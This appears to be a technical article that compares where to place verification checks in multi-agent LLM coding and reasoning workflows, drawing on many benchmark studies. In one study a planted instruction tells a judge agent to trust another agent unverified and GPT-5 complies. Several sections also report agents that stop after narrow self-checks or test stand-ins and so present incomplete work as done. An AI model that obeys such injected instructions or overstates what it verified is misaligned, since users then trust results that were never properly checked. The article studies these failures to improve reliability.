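With Claude as planner, the system with the planner's tests scored almost ten points below the one with no checks, and 20 points below Claude working alone. VeriMAP also did worse on HumanEval, where o3 and Claude alone each solved over 95% of the problems and VeriMAP solved 89.0% and 87.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a task well, writing a good plan may be harder than solving it.

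The type of test probably matters too. On MultiHopRAG, almost all the tests are plain-language criteria judged by GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues report how often each system's checks accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. These percentages appear to be shares of all tasks, because in several cases the wrongly accepted answers and the correct answers add up to almost exactly 100%. On that reading, the planner's tests accepted fewer than 40% of VeriMAP's wrong answers on the two programming benchmarks, but over 90% on the other three. The tests may have caught more errors than these figures suggest, because the system repairs many of the errors it detects and the ones that remain tend to be those it missed. Still, a pass was weak evidence that a mathematical answer was right.

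The tests also rejected correct work on 18.6% of HumanEval tasks and 21.6% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, while the generic check did so on less than 1% of either. Requiring every test to pass makes this likely. If a sound part must pass 16 tests, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the part fails about 15% of the time. Trying again doesn't help if a test is wrong, because it will reject every correct attempt. Xu and colleagues mention weighting the tests by importance as a possible improvement.

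All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. The gain from checking could now be quite a bit larger or smaller, because a stronger worker leaves fewer defects to find, while a stronger planner or judge should make fewer mistakes in checking. VeriMAP also runs its nodes one after another, even when they don't depend on each other, so the experiments test checks on individual parts in a task graph but not the parallel work for which many designers use subagents.

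### Errors with and without an orchestrator

A much larger experiment seems to show a stronger effect. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of arranging agents. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, with nine models and six benchmarks. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central orchestrator, compared with 1 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the orchestrator catching errors before it combines the outputs.

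These figures are *trace-level* measures. Kim and colleagues used the tokens in each run's logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. If one agent reports a wrong number and two others spend time reasoning about it, that effort would count even if the final answer is right. The figures therefore do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often.

The *task-level* measure is the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent. Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates allow a direct calculation:

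| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

So the agents with an orchestrator failed about as often as one agent working alone, and the independent agents failed 18% more often. That difference is real but much smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 implies. Results also varied widely by task. The orchestrated system solved 81% more tasks than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate inquiries, and 50% fewer on planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

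The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checking each subagent's output. In the independent arrangement, three agents work on the task and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized one, an orchestrator divides the task among three subagents, reads what they return, and can repeat this for up to five rounds before it writes the answer. The arrangements therefore differ in how they divide and combine the work and how often agents can revise it, as well as in whether an agent checks the subagents' outputs. To isolate the effect of checking, an experiment would have to keep the orchestrator and the number of rounds the same and vary only whether the orchestrator can reject a subagent's output.

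The types of error give some idea of what the orchestrator contributed. Agents overlooked facts already established in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, but in 8.3% under an orchestrator. An orchestrator can notice a missing fact by comparing reports, while a check of a single part might not reveal it. Arithmetic and unit errors, which a part check should find, fell much less, from 23.2% to 18.3%.

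Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict performance from the properties of each configuration. Error amplification had no significant effect (*p* = 0.66) once the regression included the other measures of coordination. They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors does.

### A bound on how errors multiply

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a difference. Its theorem concerns *n* subagents whose outputs are each wrong with probability *p*, independently of one another. The combined result fails if at least one wrong output gets through. The amplification factor *A* is the probability of this failure divided by *p*.

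- If nobody checks the outputs, *A* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] / *p*, which is at most *n*.
- If a central reviewer catches each error with probability *d*, an error gets through with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Then *A* = [1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*] / *p*, which is at most *n*(1 − *d*).

Both limits hold because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. In Banu's example, three subagents write parts of a software change, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Without a reviewer, the change fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so *A* is 2.71. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers the probability to 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143 and *A* to 1.43.

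The algebra is right, but it supports less than it seems to, because the factor *n* compares a whole product with a single part. The amplification comes from needing three correct parts, however many agents write them. One agent that wrote all three, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that every detected error is repaired. If rework succeeds only 70% of the time, a reviewer who detects half of the errors removes 35% of them, and the example's failure rate rises from 14.3% to 18.3%. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark of how multi-agent systems handle failures, reports that recovery differs sharply between tool faults and latent faults, and that retrying does not repair the latent ones. The theorem further assumes that the reviewer never rejects good work, although VeriMAP's tests often did, and that subagents err independently,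 which is doubtful when they share a plan.

The most important point for placement is that the theorem holds regardless of when the check happens. A final check that caught and removed each defect with the same probability *d* would satisfy the same inequality. The case for checking parts therefore depends on whether *d* is higher, or rework takes fewer resources, for a part than for the finished product. The theorem takes *d* as given, so it can't show that *d* is higher for parts.

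Banu finds Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 consistent in direction with his bounds, though he warns against using them to estimate *n* or *d*. But he describes the figures as ratios of failure rates, whereas the revised paper presents them as trace-level measures. With three subagents, the theorem's factor can't exceed 3, so it can't equal 17.2 or 4.4, and these figures neither confirm nor refute the theorem.

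### Planted faults and feedback loops

Introducing errors on purpose can also show what checks catch. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) inserted 15 types of fault into three existing multi-agent systems by altering prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or misdirecting messages. They ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the share of tasks solved without the fault that the system still solves with it.

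The most useful contrast is between MetaGPT and Table-Critic. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, each building on the one before. Table-Critic answers questions about tables using a feedback loop. One agent proposes an answer with its reasoning, a judge examines it, and another agent revises the answer if the judge finds an error.

| Planted fault | Robustness of MetaGPT | Robustness of Table-Critic |
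|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague task from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent's output | as low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The loop handled bad plans and confused roles well, which supports checking work before passing it on. It handled faulty tasks much less well. A judge given a contradictory task has no sound requirement to check the answer against.

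The last row shows a different weakness. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the first agent without verification, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction, and in about 94% of its failed cases the judge accepted the faulty reasoning without starting a revision. DeepSeek-V3 often didn't follow it and so caught more errors. A Python test avoids this weakness because no instruction to the judge can switch it off.

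Some faults needed no judge. MetaGPT and Table-Critic generally recovered from malformed tool calls because the tool returned an error and the system tried again. MetaGPT's robustness also stayed above 93% when messages were duplicated or sent in circles, because its ordinary program code filters them. A designer can therefore reserve model-based checks for errors that produce no error message.

The two systems do different tasks, and a faulty plan would probably do more harm to a program than to an answer about a table, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of feedback loops. Table-Critic's judge examines successive versions of one answer, so the study does not show how well separate checks on parallel parts would work.

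### Global requirements in local tests

One objection to part checks is that they test each part only against its own specification, so they can miss a wrong instruction or a defect in how the parts interact. This risk is especially high with VeriMAP's workers, which are never given the overall task.

Xu and colleagues reply that the planner has access to the global requirements and can write them into the local tests. If those requirements include whole-dollar inputs for the layout module, the planner can require the converter to return whole dollars and have that tested before the merge, and neither the worker nor the checker needs the reason.

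They illustrate this with a problem from the Olympiads benchmark. It asks whether there is a value of *x* for which the equation

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

has no solution for any *a*. In both MAP-V and VeriMAP, a worker solved the equation for *a*, which gives a fraction, and noted that its denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2. It concluded that both values qualify. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is zero too, and substituting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, which holds for every *a*. Only *x* = 2 qualifies, because there the equation becomes 16 = 0.

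The generic check in MAP-V had access only to the previous step, and it accepted both values. VeriMAP's planner had connected the final step to both the original equation and the list of candidates, and had written a Python test that checked which unknowns remained in the expression. The test rejected −2, the worker received the error, and its next attempt was correct. The check was still local because it examined one subtask's output, but it used information from elsewhere in the task graph.

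This answers the objection only for requirements that the planner foresees. In the same benchmark, most of VeriMAP's remaining wrong answers had apparently passed every test. A planner that misreads the task will write the misreading into both the instruction and the test, so the worker's output will pass the test and still be wrong. Table-Critic's poor results on contradictory and vague tasks point to the same problem.

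Better planners should help, but training one is not straightforward. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 examples, each pairing a plan that had worked with a worse one. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.9% on Olympiads but fell from 78.2% to 64.8% on MultiHopRAG.

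## The case for checking only the combined result

When a planner misreads a task, its tests for each part can repeat the mistake. A final check can avoid this by comparing the finished product with the user's own request. For example, someone who wants a monthly spending report doesn't say what the currency converter should return, but knows what a correct report looks like and may have an old bank statement with known totals. If the orchestrator runs the finished program on that statement, a wrong total exposes a fault in any of the four modules, even if the planner misunderstood what that module should do.

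Part checks also use tokens that a subagent could have spent on the part itself. Some of those tokens are spent catching faults that later agents would have repaired anyway, and some evidence suggests that faults in the middle of a workflow harm the result least. When parts are rarely defective, most part checks find nothing. In the lamp factory, a final check alone cost less than four part checks when only 1% of parts were defective, although it let more bad lamps through.

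### Tests that need a finished program

The best available test often can't run on a single part. Lyu and colleagues used two benchmarks that differ in this respect. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library, and its hidden tests check each module on its own. ProgramBench gives the agent some documentation and a working copy of the program it must rebuild, called the *reference program*. Its hidden tests run the whole rebuilt program and compare its output, exit code and written files with those of the reference program.

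After five minutes on NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.2% of the tests with subagents and 16.9% without them, because finished modules pass tests there straight away. On ProgramBench, both scores were zero at that point, because no test can pass until a file connects the modules into a program. The main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes when it had subagents and 9.0 minutes when it worked alone.

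Each benchmark contributed 30 randomly drawn tasks. In the runs with subagents, the main agent could decide whether to delegate and how to check the results.

| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
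| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

These gains are small compared with the noise. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, subagents helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol comes from a single task. One agent did as well or better at equal cost.

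The subagents' role matters more here than the size of the gain. In one full set of ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, and only two of them wrote any of the product's code. The rest tried out the reference program and reported how it behaved, while the main agent did the writing. So there were almost no parts to check, and the extra spending went mostly toward finding out what the whole program should do. By contrast, nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote code on the 15 tasks for which Lyu and colleagues made this count.

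### Agents that stop after a narrow check

Subagents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked at how single agents finish them. They manually read the ends of 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs across seven tasks. In every run, the agent stopped soon after one of its own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed.

On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program against a working database. It pointed both programs at servers that didn't exist and compared the connection errors. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, it merged normal output and error messages into one stream before comparing the two programs, so it couldn't notice that its own program sent error messages to the wrong channel. That fault accounted for 56 to 75 failed hidden tests in a run.

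The one-sentence instruction that helped so much on atlas, the database schema tool, addresses this weakness. Since the agent first has to record how the reference program behaves, it prepares its final check before it writes any code. Lyu and colleagues tried the instruction on 16 hard tasks with three generations of the model:

| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction | Extra cost of subagents | Extra cost of the instruction |
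|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction produced about three quarters of the average gain from subagents for less than a fifth of the extra cost. A few tasks account for most of the instruction's average gain. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 from subagents, while atlas and gittype each improved by more than 25 points.

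The newer models responded less to the instruction. GPT-6 Sol hardly tested more when told to, and GPT-6.1 Sol made about half as many comparisons with the reference program as it did without the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for more than an hour before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably had less left to find. A single set of runs with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 suggests that the gains come from persistence. Working alone on atlas, it stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passing. It reached 91.5% with the instruction, and 91.1% in a run totaling four hours in which Lyu and colleagues simply told it to keep comparing each time it stopped.

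A final check of this sort needs something to compare the product with. NL2Repo has no reference program, so on four of its hard tasks Lyu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification instead. The model scored lower with this instruction than without it on all four tasks.

In another trial, on the library sqlparse, the agents received 93 of the 461 hidden tests and were scored on the remaining 368. A single agent passed 86.7%, and two runs with subagents passed 86.1% and 87.0%. Without the visible tests, the averages were 71.5% for a single agent and 82.0% with subagents. The visible tests thus removed the advantage of subagents. But these tests call individual functions, so an orchestrator could also have run many of them before the merge.

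### Damage after the parts come back

Checking a part can't reveal a defect that an agent introduces after the check. Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often agents do this, from long runs in which they told the main agent to use up to 20 subagents. Each subagent was to be responsible for one module and test it against the reference program before returning it.

Twelve of these runs were checked for sustained losses. A loss counted as sustained if at least five hidden tests went from passing to failing between two saved versions of the program and still failed in the next one. There were 30 such intervals, with 454 lost tests. In 24 of the intervals, which contain 386 of the lost tests (85%), only the main agent was writing product code.

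Some of this damage was to work that subagents had already returned. In 70 runs where subagents wrote code, the main agent made 12 harmful edits to their modules, across seven runs. After these edits, 197 hidden tests that had been passing failed, and 108 of them never passed again. A module could therefore pass its own check and still be broken in the final program, even if no individually good edits conflicted.

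More often, the main agent broke code that many features share. In a run that rebuilt solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, it added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line in Solidity contains. During the half hour when it added this rule and a second faulty one, 160 hidden tests stopped passing, and 157 of them still failed at the end. No subagent had returned any code in that run, and single agents made the same sort of mistake in long runs. The danger therefore comes from any late edit to shared code, including edits made while merging.

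The solar run also shows how a final check can miss such damage. The main agent re-tested after its edits, but it used stored one-line programs that never reached the faulty rules. In 11 intervals across the 12 runs, re-running a stored set of inputs showed no difference from the reference program while hidden tests were failing. These intervals contain 54% of the lost tests. Lyu and colleagues recommend using new inputs for the check after integration.

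Their next experiment supports that advice. They gave the broken solar program to four new sessions, two with subagents and two without. All four wrote their own multi-line inputs, hit the line-break fault within 4 to 38 minutes and fixed it, and later fixed the second fault. Later agents can evidently fix earlier mistakes if they test the whole program in a new way.

Unfinished work can also look worse than it is. One of the long runs, on a tool that compresses web style sheets, scored 0.7% after an hour because the program was saved in the middle of an edit. The run finished at 77.7%. A check at that moment would have led to requests for repairs that the agents were about to make anyway.

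### Who should check the finished program

After the merge, the orchestrator can check the combined result itself or give the job to subagents. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, compared these arrangements on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, with three runs of each. They told the orchestrator which stage to give to subagents and had it do the other stages itself. The table shows the results when GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role. The ranges cover two schedules, one in which the orchestrator waits for its subagents and one in which it keeps working.

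| What the subagents do | What the orchestrator does | Score (0 to 1) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent) | Everything | 0.58 | $0.38 |
| Write code | Plans, integrates and checks the result | 0.59–0.60 | $0.78–0.84 |
| Check the program | Plans and writes | 0.59–0.60 | $1.07–1.15 |
| Explore and plan | Writes and checks | 0.63–0.64 | $1.12–1.24 |
| Work at all three stages | Divides the work and integrates it | 0.63 | $2.29–2.55 |

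An orchestrator that integrated its subagents' code and checked the result itself scored as well as one that used subagents only as checkers, at about three quarters of the cost. Neither did much better than a single agent. However, this comparison doesn't test checking the parts against checking only the combined result, because both arrangements include checks of the whole program. The subagents that write code are also instructed to test their own files, and the orchestrator's prompt includes a warning not to treat a pass on those tests as proof that the combined program works.

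Adding more checkers helped little. With GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrator and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as the checkers, the score rose between two and four checkers and then levelled off. In a team of 16, each checker received a shorter assignment and ran the reference program 4.7 times on average, compared with 8.1 times in a team of two.

Exploration was the best use of subagents, giving the same score as using them at every stage for about half the cost. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, since in both studies the most helpful spending was on finding out what the finished program should do. Each recorded behaviour can then serve as a test case in the final check.

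ProgramBench favours exploration, because agents have to discover the requirements by running a program. Samway and colleagues also tried Commit0-Lite, where each task comes with skeleton code and a full set of unit tests. Subagents helped most as coders in eight of the ten settings on that benchmark. The evidence is weak, because there were only 16 tasks and one run per setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol already gets a perfect score on most of the tasks. But it makes sense that waiting for the finished program has less of an advantage when the parts already have good tests.

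### When a check at a hand-off pays for itself

Under a fixed token limit, every check takes tokens away from the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a condition for when a check is worthwhile. It models a chain of steps, each done by a new agent that starts from the previous agent's summary. Each step has a single token budget that has to cover the summary, the work, the check and one retry.

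Let *e* be the probability that the agent gets the step wrong with the tokens that remain after setting some aside for the check and the retry. The checker has a detection rate *q*, but with probability ρ it shares the cause of the agent's error and misses it. Its effective detection rate is then *d* = *q*(1 − ρ). If a retry fails with probability *r*, the checked step fails with probability

*e*(1 − *d*) + *e* × *d* × *r* = *e*[1 − *d*(1 − *r*)].

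The first term covers errors that the checker misses, and the second covers errors that it catches but the retry doesn't fix. The check is worthwhile if this probability is no higher than *e*₀, the failure rate of an unchecked agent that uses all of those tokens for the work.

Suppose a subagent has 10,000 tokens and fails 10% of the time when it uses them all on the work. A check takes 2,000 tokens and a retry needs another 2,000 in reserve, which leaves 6,000 for the work. With 6,000 tokens, the subagent fails at a rate *e* before any check. The checker has a detection rate of 0.8 but shares a quarter of the subagent's blind spots, so its effective detection rate, *d*, is 0.6. If half of all retries fail, the checked step fails with probability 0.7*e*, and the check reduces failures only if *e* is below 0.10 / 0.7, or about 14.3%. The check is therefore worthwhile if losing 4,000 tokens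 raises the subagent's own failure rate to 13%, but not if it raises the rate to 16%.

The threshold depends heavily on how independent the checker is. With no shared blind spots, the check is worthwhile up to a failure rate of 16.7%. If the checker shares half of the blind spots, the limit drops to 12.5%. On these terms, part checks for the four modules of the spending-report program would take up 16,000 of 40,000 tokens. A designer who checks only the finished program can leave all 16,000 with the subagents or use some of them for one thorough test.

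The model sets aside tokens for a retry at every step, although in the example fewer than one step in ten would need one. Checking would therefore be cheaper than the model implies for a user who pays only for tokens used. On the other hand, the model ignores wrong rejections, as Banu's theorem does, so it overstates how well checkers work. It also requires every step to succeed, so it can't represent a later agent repairing an earlier step.

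Part of the model, however, supports checks at hand-offs. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may be less likely to repeat an agent's errors than the agent is when it reviews its own work. If so, checks are more useful at the boundaries between agents. This is a hypothesis that they did not test.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests a risk in using a model to judge the final result. Anchan and Sen gave the open model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems, with an instruction at the top to end with an answer line in a set format. They placed up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instruction and the problem. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 5.5% with no added text to 6.0% with the most, but the share of responses without the required line rose from zero to 25.5%. A model judging a long merged result could miss a requirement in the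 same way, whereas an executable test would not. Repeating the requirement next to the question might help, as Anchan and Sen expect, but they didn't test this.

### When the final check is too narrow

The main objection to relying on a final check is that agents often don't make a proper one. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 models on 61 tasks in existing software projects. In each task, a user asks for a feature and then adds requirements as the work goes on. Automated tests check the new behaviour and everything the user asked for earlier.

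In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either left out a relevant check along the path a user would take or tested a stand-in, such as a helper function or placeholder code. In one example, an internal merge routine passed the agent's own test while the live service still used the old code. Feng and colleagues looked for these problems only in failed runs, so the figure doesn't show how often successful agents skipped the same checks, or how many failures a better check would have prevented.

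Many of these agents had tested a part and treated the result as if it covered the whole. That supports checking the finished product, but a designer can't assume that an agent told to do a final check will do one. The workflow has to specify the steps a user would take, for example by requiring the orchestrator to run the spending-report program from the command line on a real bank statement and read the report it prints.

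The amount of checking also has to grow with the size of the product. In experiments by Samway and colleagues, the orchestrator ran the reference program only five or six times after the last subagent reported, whether it was integrating two modules or sixteen. That is almost three runs per module for two modules, but only about one run for every three modules when there are sixteen.

Even a good final check helps only if the agents can repair what it finds. When Feng and colleagues told agents which behaviour was failing, only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct within two attempts. The agent had already got these stages wrong once, so they were harder than average. When an agent did repair an individual requirement, another stated requirement still failed in 20.9% of cases.

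Feng and colleagues also varied when the models received requirements and reports of failures. The final tests were the same each time.

| How the user works with the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Gives all requirements at the start, for one session | 40.3% |
| Gives requirements in stages | 51.6% |
| Gives requirements in stages and reports failures | 64.1% |

Reporting failures raised token use by 47.2%, and the agents in both staged arrangements had more chances to revise their work, so the improvement can't be attributed to earlier checking alone. Still, the results are evidence against leaving every check until the end. The tests ran on the whole program as it stood at each stage. An orchestrator can do something similar by merging one module at a time and running the program after each merge.

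## The case for checking a few chosen points

Merging one module at a time and testing after each merge puts checks between the parts and the finished product. A designer can also choose those points by asking where a defect would do the most harm. In the spending-report program, a mistake in the plan can spoil all four modules, whereas a misaligned column in the layout module spoils one page. If the budget covers only two checks, the designer should probably place them by likely harm rather than pick two modules at random.

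The all-or-nothing result and branch and bound help only a designer who knows the defect rates and costs. A rule based only on the graph's shape could guide an orchestrator's checks from the first run of a new task graph.

### Measuring the harm of a fault at each node

Ro and colleagues derived such a rule for Sherlock, their system for running agent workflows. They had a language model generate more than 100 task graphs for problems from three benchmarks: CoTCollection (instructions that need several steps of reasoning), OMEGA (mathematics) and HumanEval. They then broke one node at a time, in three ways.

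| Fault | How Ro and colleagues injected it | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its instructions or role | Change the node's instructions | 28.63% |
| The agent loses information from earlier nodes | Delete some or all of the earlier history | 18.68% |
| The agent reasons wrongly or its code fails | Replace the node's output with a faulty one | 52.69% |

The shares come from Cemri and colleagues' earlier analysis of how multi-agent systems fail in practice. Ro and colleagues left out control-flow failures, such as repeated steps, and failures of verification.

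After each injection, they re-ran everything downstream of the broken node and compared the final result with that of the undisturbed run. They turned off random sampling so that chance differences would not count as damage. A node's *vulnerability* is the expected loss of final accuracy, averaged over the faults:

vulnerability(*n*) = E[Δ].

Suppose a fault in one node's instructions lowers final accuracy by 10 points on average, lost information by 5 and a faulty output by 30. The node's vulnerability is 0.286 × 10 + 0.187 × 5 + 0.527 × 30, or about 19.6 points.

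In more than 15,000 execution traces, faults in the terminal node (the last step) did the most damage, because no later step could repair them. Faults in initial nodes came next, since a misread instruction can affect the whole graph. Faults in intermediate nodes did the least damage, because later agents often corrected them. A node's vulnerability rose strongly with fan-in, the number of nodes that feed into it, but had little or no relation to fan-out, the number of later nodes that use its output.

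### Running the placement rule by hand

Based on these findings, Sherlock ranks the terminal node first, the initial node second, and the intermediate nodes after them in order of decreasing fan-in. With a budget of *k* checks, it checks the first *k* nodes in this ranking.

Suppose someone asks for a written summary of a year's spending. One agent plans the work, three subagents analyse the bank statements, the card statements and the cash receipts, a fifth step merges their figures into a table, and a sixth writes the summary:

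plan → (bank, card, cash) → table → summary

| Node | Position | Fan-in | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Terminal | 1 | 1 |
| Plan | Initial | 0 | 2 |
| Table | Intermediate | 3 | 3 |
| Bank, card, cash | Intermediate | 1 each | 4 to 6, tied |

If only one check is possible, it goes at the end. Three checks cover the summary, the plan and the table, so nobody examines the three analyses before the merge. A fourth check would go to one of the analyses, but the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them.

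In the spending-report program, the merge is the last step, so the finished program comes first on the list, the plan comes second, and four modules tie for third. With two checks, the rule is to check the finished program and the plan.

### What high fan-in does and does not show

Ro and colleagues measured a merge's vulnerability by breaking the merge itself. They found that a faulty merge does a lot of harm, which is a reason to check its output but not direct evidence for checking its inputs. The case for checking the inputs depends on how vulnerable the nodes that produce them are, and intermediate nodes scored lowest on vulnerability. Merges also tend to come late in a graph, so part of the apparent effect of fan-in may be due to position.

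Vulnerability measures how much damage a fault does, but the benefit of a check also depends on how often the node fails. Suppose an ordinary program builds the table and fails in 1% of runs, losing 40 points each time, while the agent reading the card statements fails in 20% of runs, losing 15 points each time. If we count only the errors that arise at each node, a perfect check would save an average of 0.4 points per run on the table and 3 points on the card analysis, but the rule still puts the table first because each failure there does more damage.

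In practice too, a less frequent kind of failure can do more harm. *AgentEval* (2026), which presents a method for scoring each step of a workflow, reports that execution failures made up 42–55% of failures, but that lost context did more damage, with an average downstream amplification factor of 3.2.

A check on the table might also catch the card error, but only if the error is still visible there, which the vulnerability score doesn't measure. A missing payment that is easy to notice next to the card statement is hard to notice in a table of yearly totals. So the rule can lead a designer to a merge without showing whether the check should go before or after it.

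### Choosing the checker

Once Sherlock has chosen the nodes, it picks a checker for each. It scores every candidate as

utility = accuracy gain − λ × cost,

where λ is the price the user puts on cost. Suppose one checker adds 10 points of accuracy at a cost of 2 units and another adds 12 points at a cost of 8. If λ is 1 point per unit, their utilities are 8 and 4, and the cheaper checker wins. If λ is 0.2, they are 9.6 and 10.4, and the dearer one wins. A small trained model reads the task and predicts which checker has the highest utility.

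The choice of check can matter more than the decision to check at all. On GTA, a benchmark of tool use, the basic agent was right 65.8% of the time. Ro and colleagues then sampled several answers and had a judge model write a new answer to represent the majority, and accuracy fell to 39.7%. When the same judge instead picked the existing answer closest to the majority, accuracy rose to 71.4%. They suggest the written answers did worse because the judge's specialised training had weakened its ability to follow formatting instructions.

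A weaker judge may be good enough to detect a failure but not to identify its cause. In *AgentEval*, GPT-4o-mini detected 83% of failures and identified root causes with 65% accuracy, compared with 89% and 72% for GPT-4o.

### What Sherlock achieved

Ro and colleagues found that Sherlock raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with running the same workflows unchecked. Verification also cost 26.0% less with Sherlock than with AFlow, which searches for a good workflow by gradually adding steps such as debates between agents.

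These figures reflect both the placement rule and the choice of checker. To isolate placement, Ro and colleagues kept the method of choosing checkers fixed and compared their rule with random and evenly spaced checks under the same budget. The rule gave higher accuracy with less spending. But random placement often misses the last node, so some of the advantage may come from always having a final check.

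The agents doing the work were also weak by current standards. They ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which solved only 60.8% of HumanEval problems unaided. A stronger agent makes fewer errors and may repair more of those it receives, which could change the size of the gain and the order of the nodes. Ro and colleagues also fitted the rule to three benchmarks, then evaluated the system on two of them and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that replaced HumanEval. They recommend learning a new rule for a new domain if necessary.

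### Does position predict harm?

Later experiments support early checks on shared information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into either the input that all agents share or one agent's input. They tested six workflows with three Qwen models on questions that require evidence from several documents. Errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

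This seems to conflict with Sherlock's finding that fan-out doesn't matter. A possible explanation is that a later agent can correct a bad plan if it also sees the user's request, but not if the request itself contains the error. The small effect of a single faulty input may partly reflect the workflows tested, which include voting and debate, where agents work on the same question and can outvote the one that went wrong. If no other agent does the same work as a faulty module, such as a broken currency converter, the fault would probably cause a drop of more than 2 to 4 points.

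Yu and colleagues also developed an alternative to ranking nodes by the shape of the graph. They measure how much each agent's output changes when its input changes, then combine these responses along the graph. In a test with one Qwen model, they disabled one or two agents in each workflow and used each method to choose a single agent whose instructions they would restore. Accuracy was about 32% in workflows without faults and about 17% with the faults in place. Choosing the agent by measured responses raised it to about 31%, more than choosing at random, always restoring the last agent, or restoring the agent whose own behaviour had changed most.

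The last comparison matters because an agent can behave oddly simply because it received a bad input, in which case repairing the agent leaves the cause in place. But the method needs a healthy run to compare with, and Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent. That is reasonable for a workflow that runs every day, but not for a graph that the orchestrator has just generated.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no fixed ranking of workflow stages by how much harm a disruption causes. The study covered more than 29,000 runs and compared those with disrupted messages between agents to undisturbed ones. In one set of web administration tasks, the researchers deleted either a tool's result before it got back to the agents or the finished evidence before it reached the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. Two of their three arrangements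 sent the evidence along a single path, and the third also sent a copy directly to the deciding agent.

| Lost message | Tasks solved, one path | Tasks solved, with a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 35–76% | 35–79% |
| Finished evidence | 0% | 94–100% |

The traces explain the difference. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and a single path, 110 runs lost a tool result. Of these, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 that received no further table all failed. By the time the finished evidence disappeared, the agents had stopped using tools, so only a second copy could help.

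Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on whether a later step can still recover the information. This explains Sherlock's ranking of terminal nodes, which have no later step. The ranking would mislead when an intermediate node is the last with access to important information, because that node deserves a check. In the yearly summary, this would be true of the three analyses if the table step received only their totals and could no longer open the statements.

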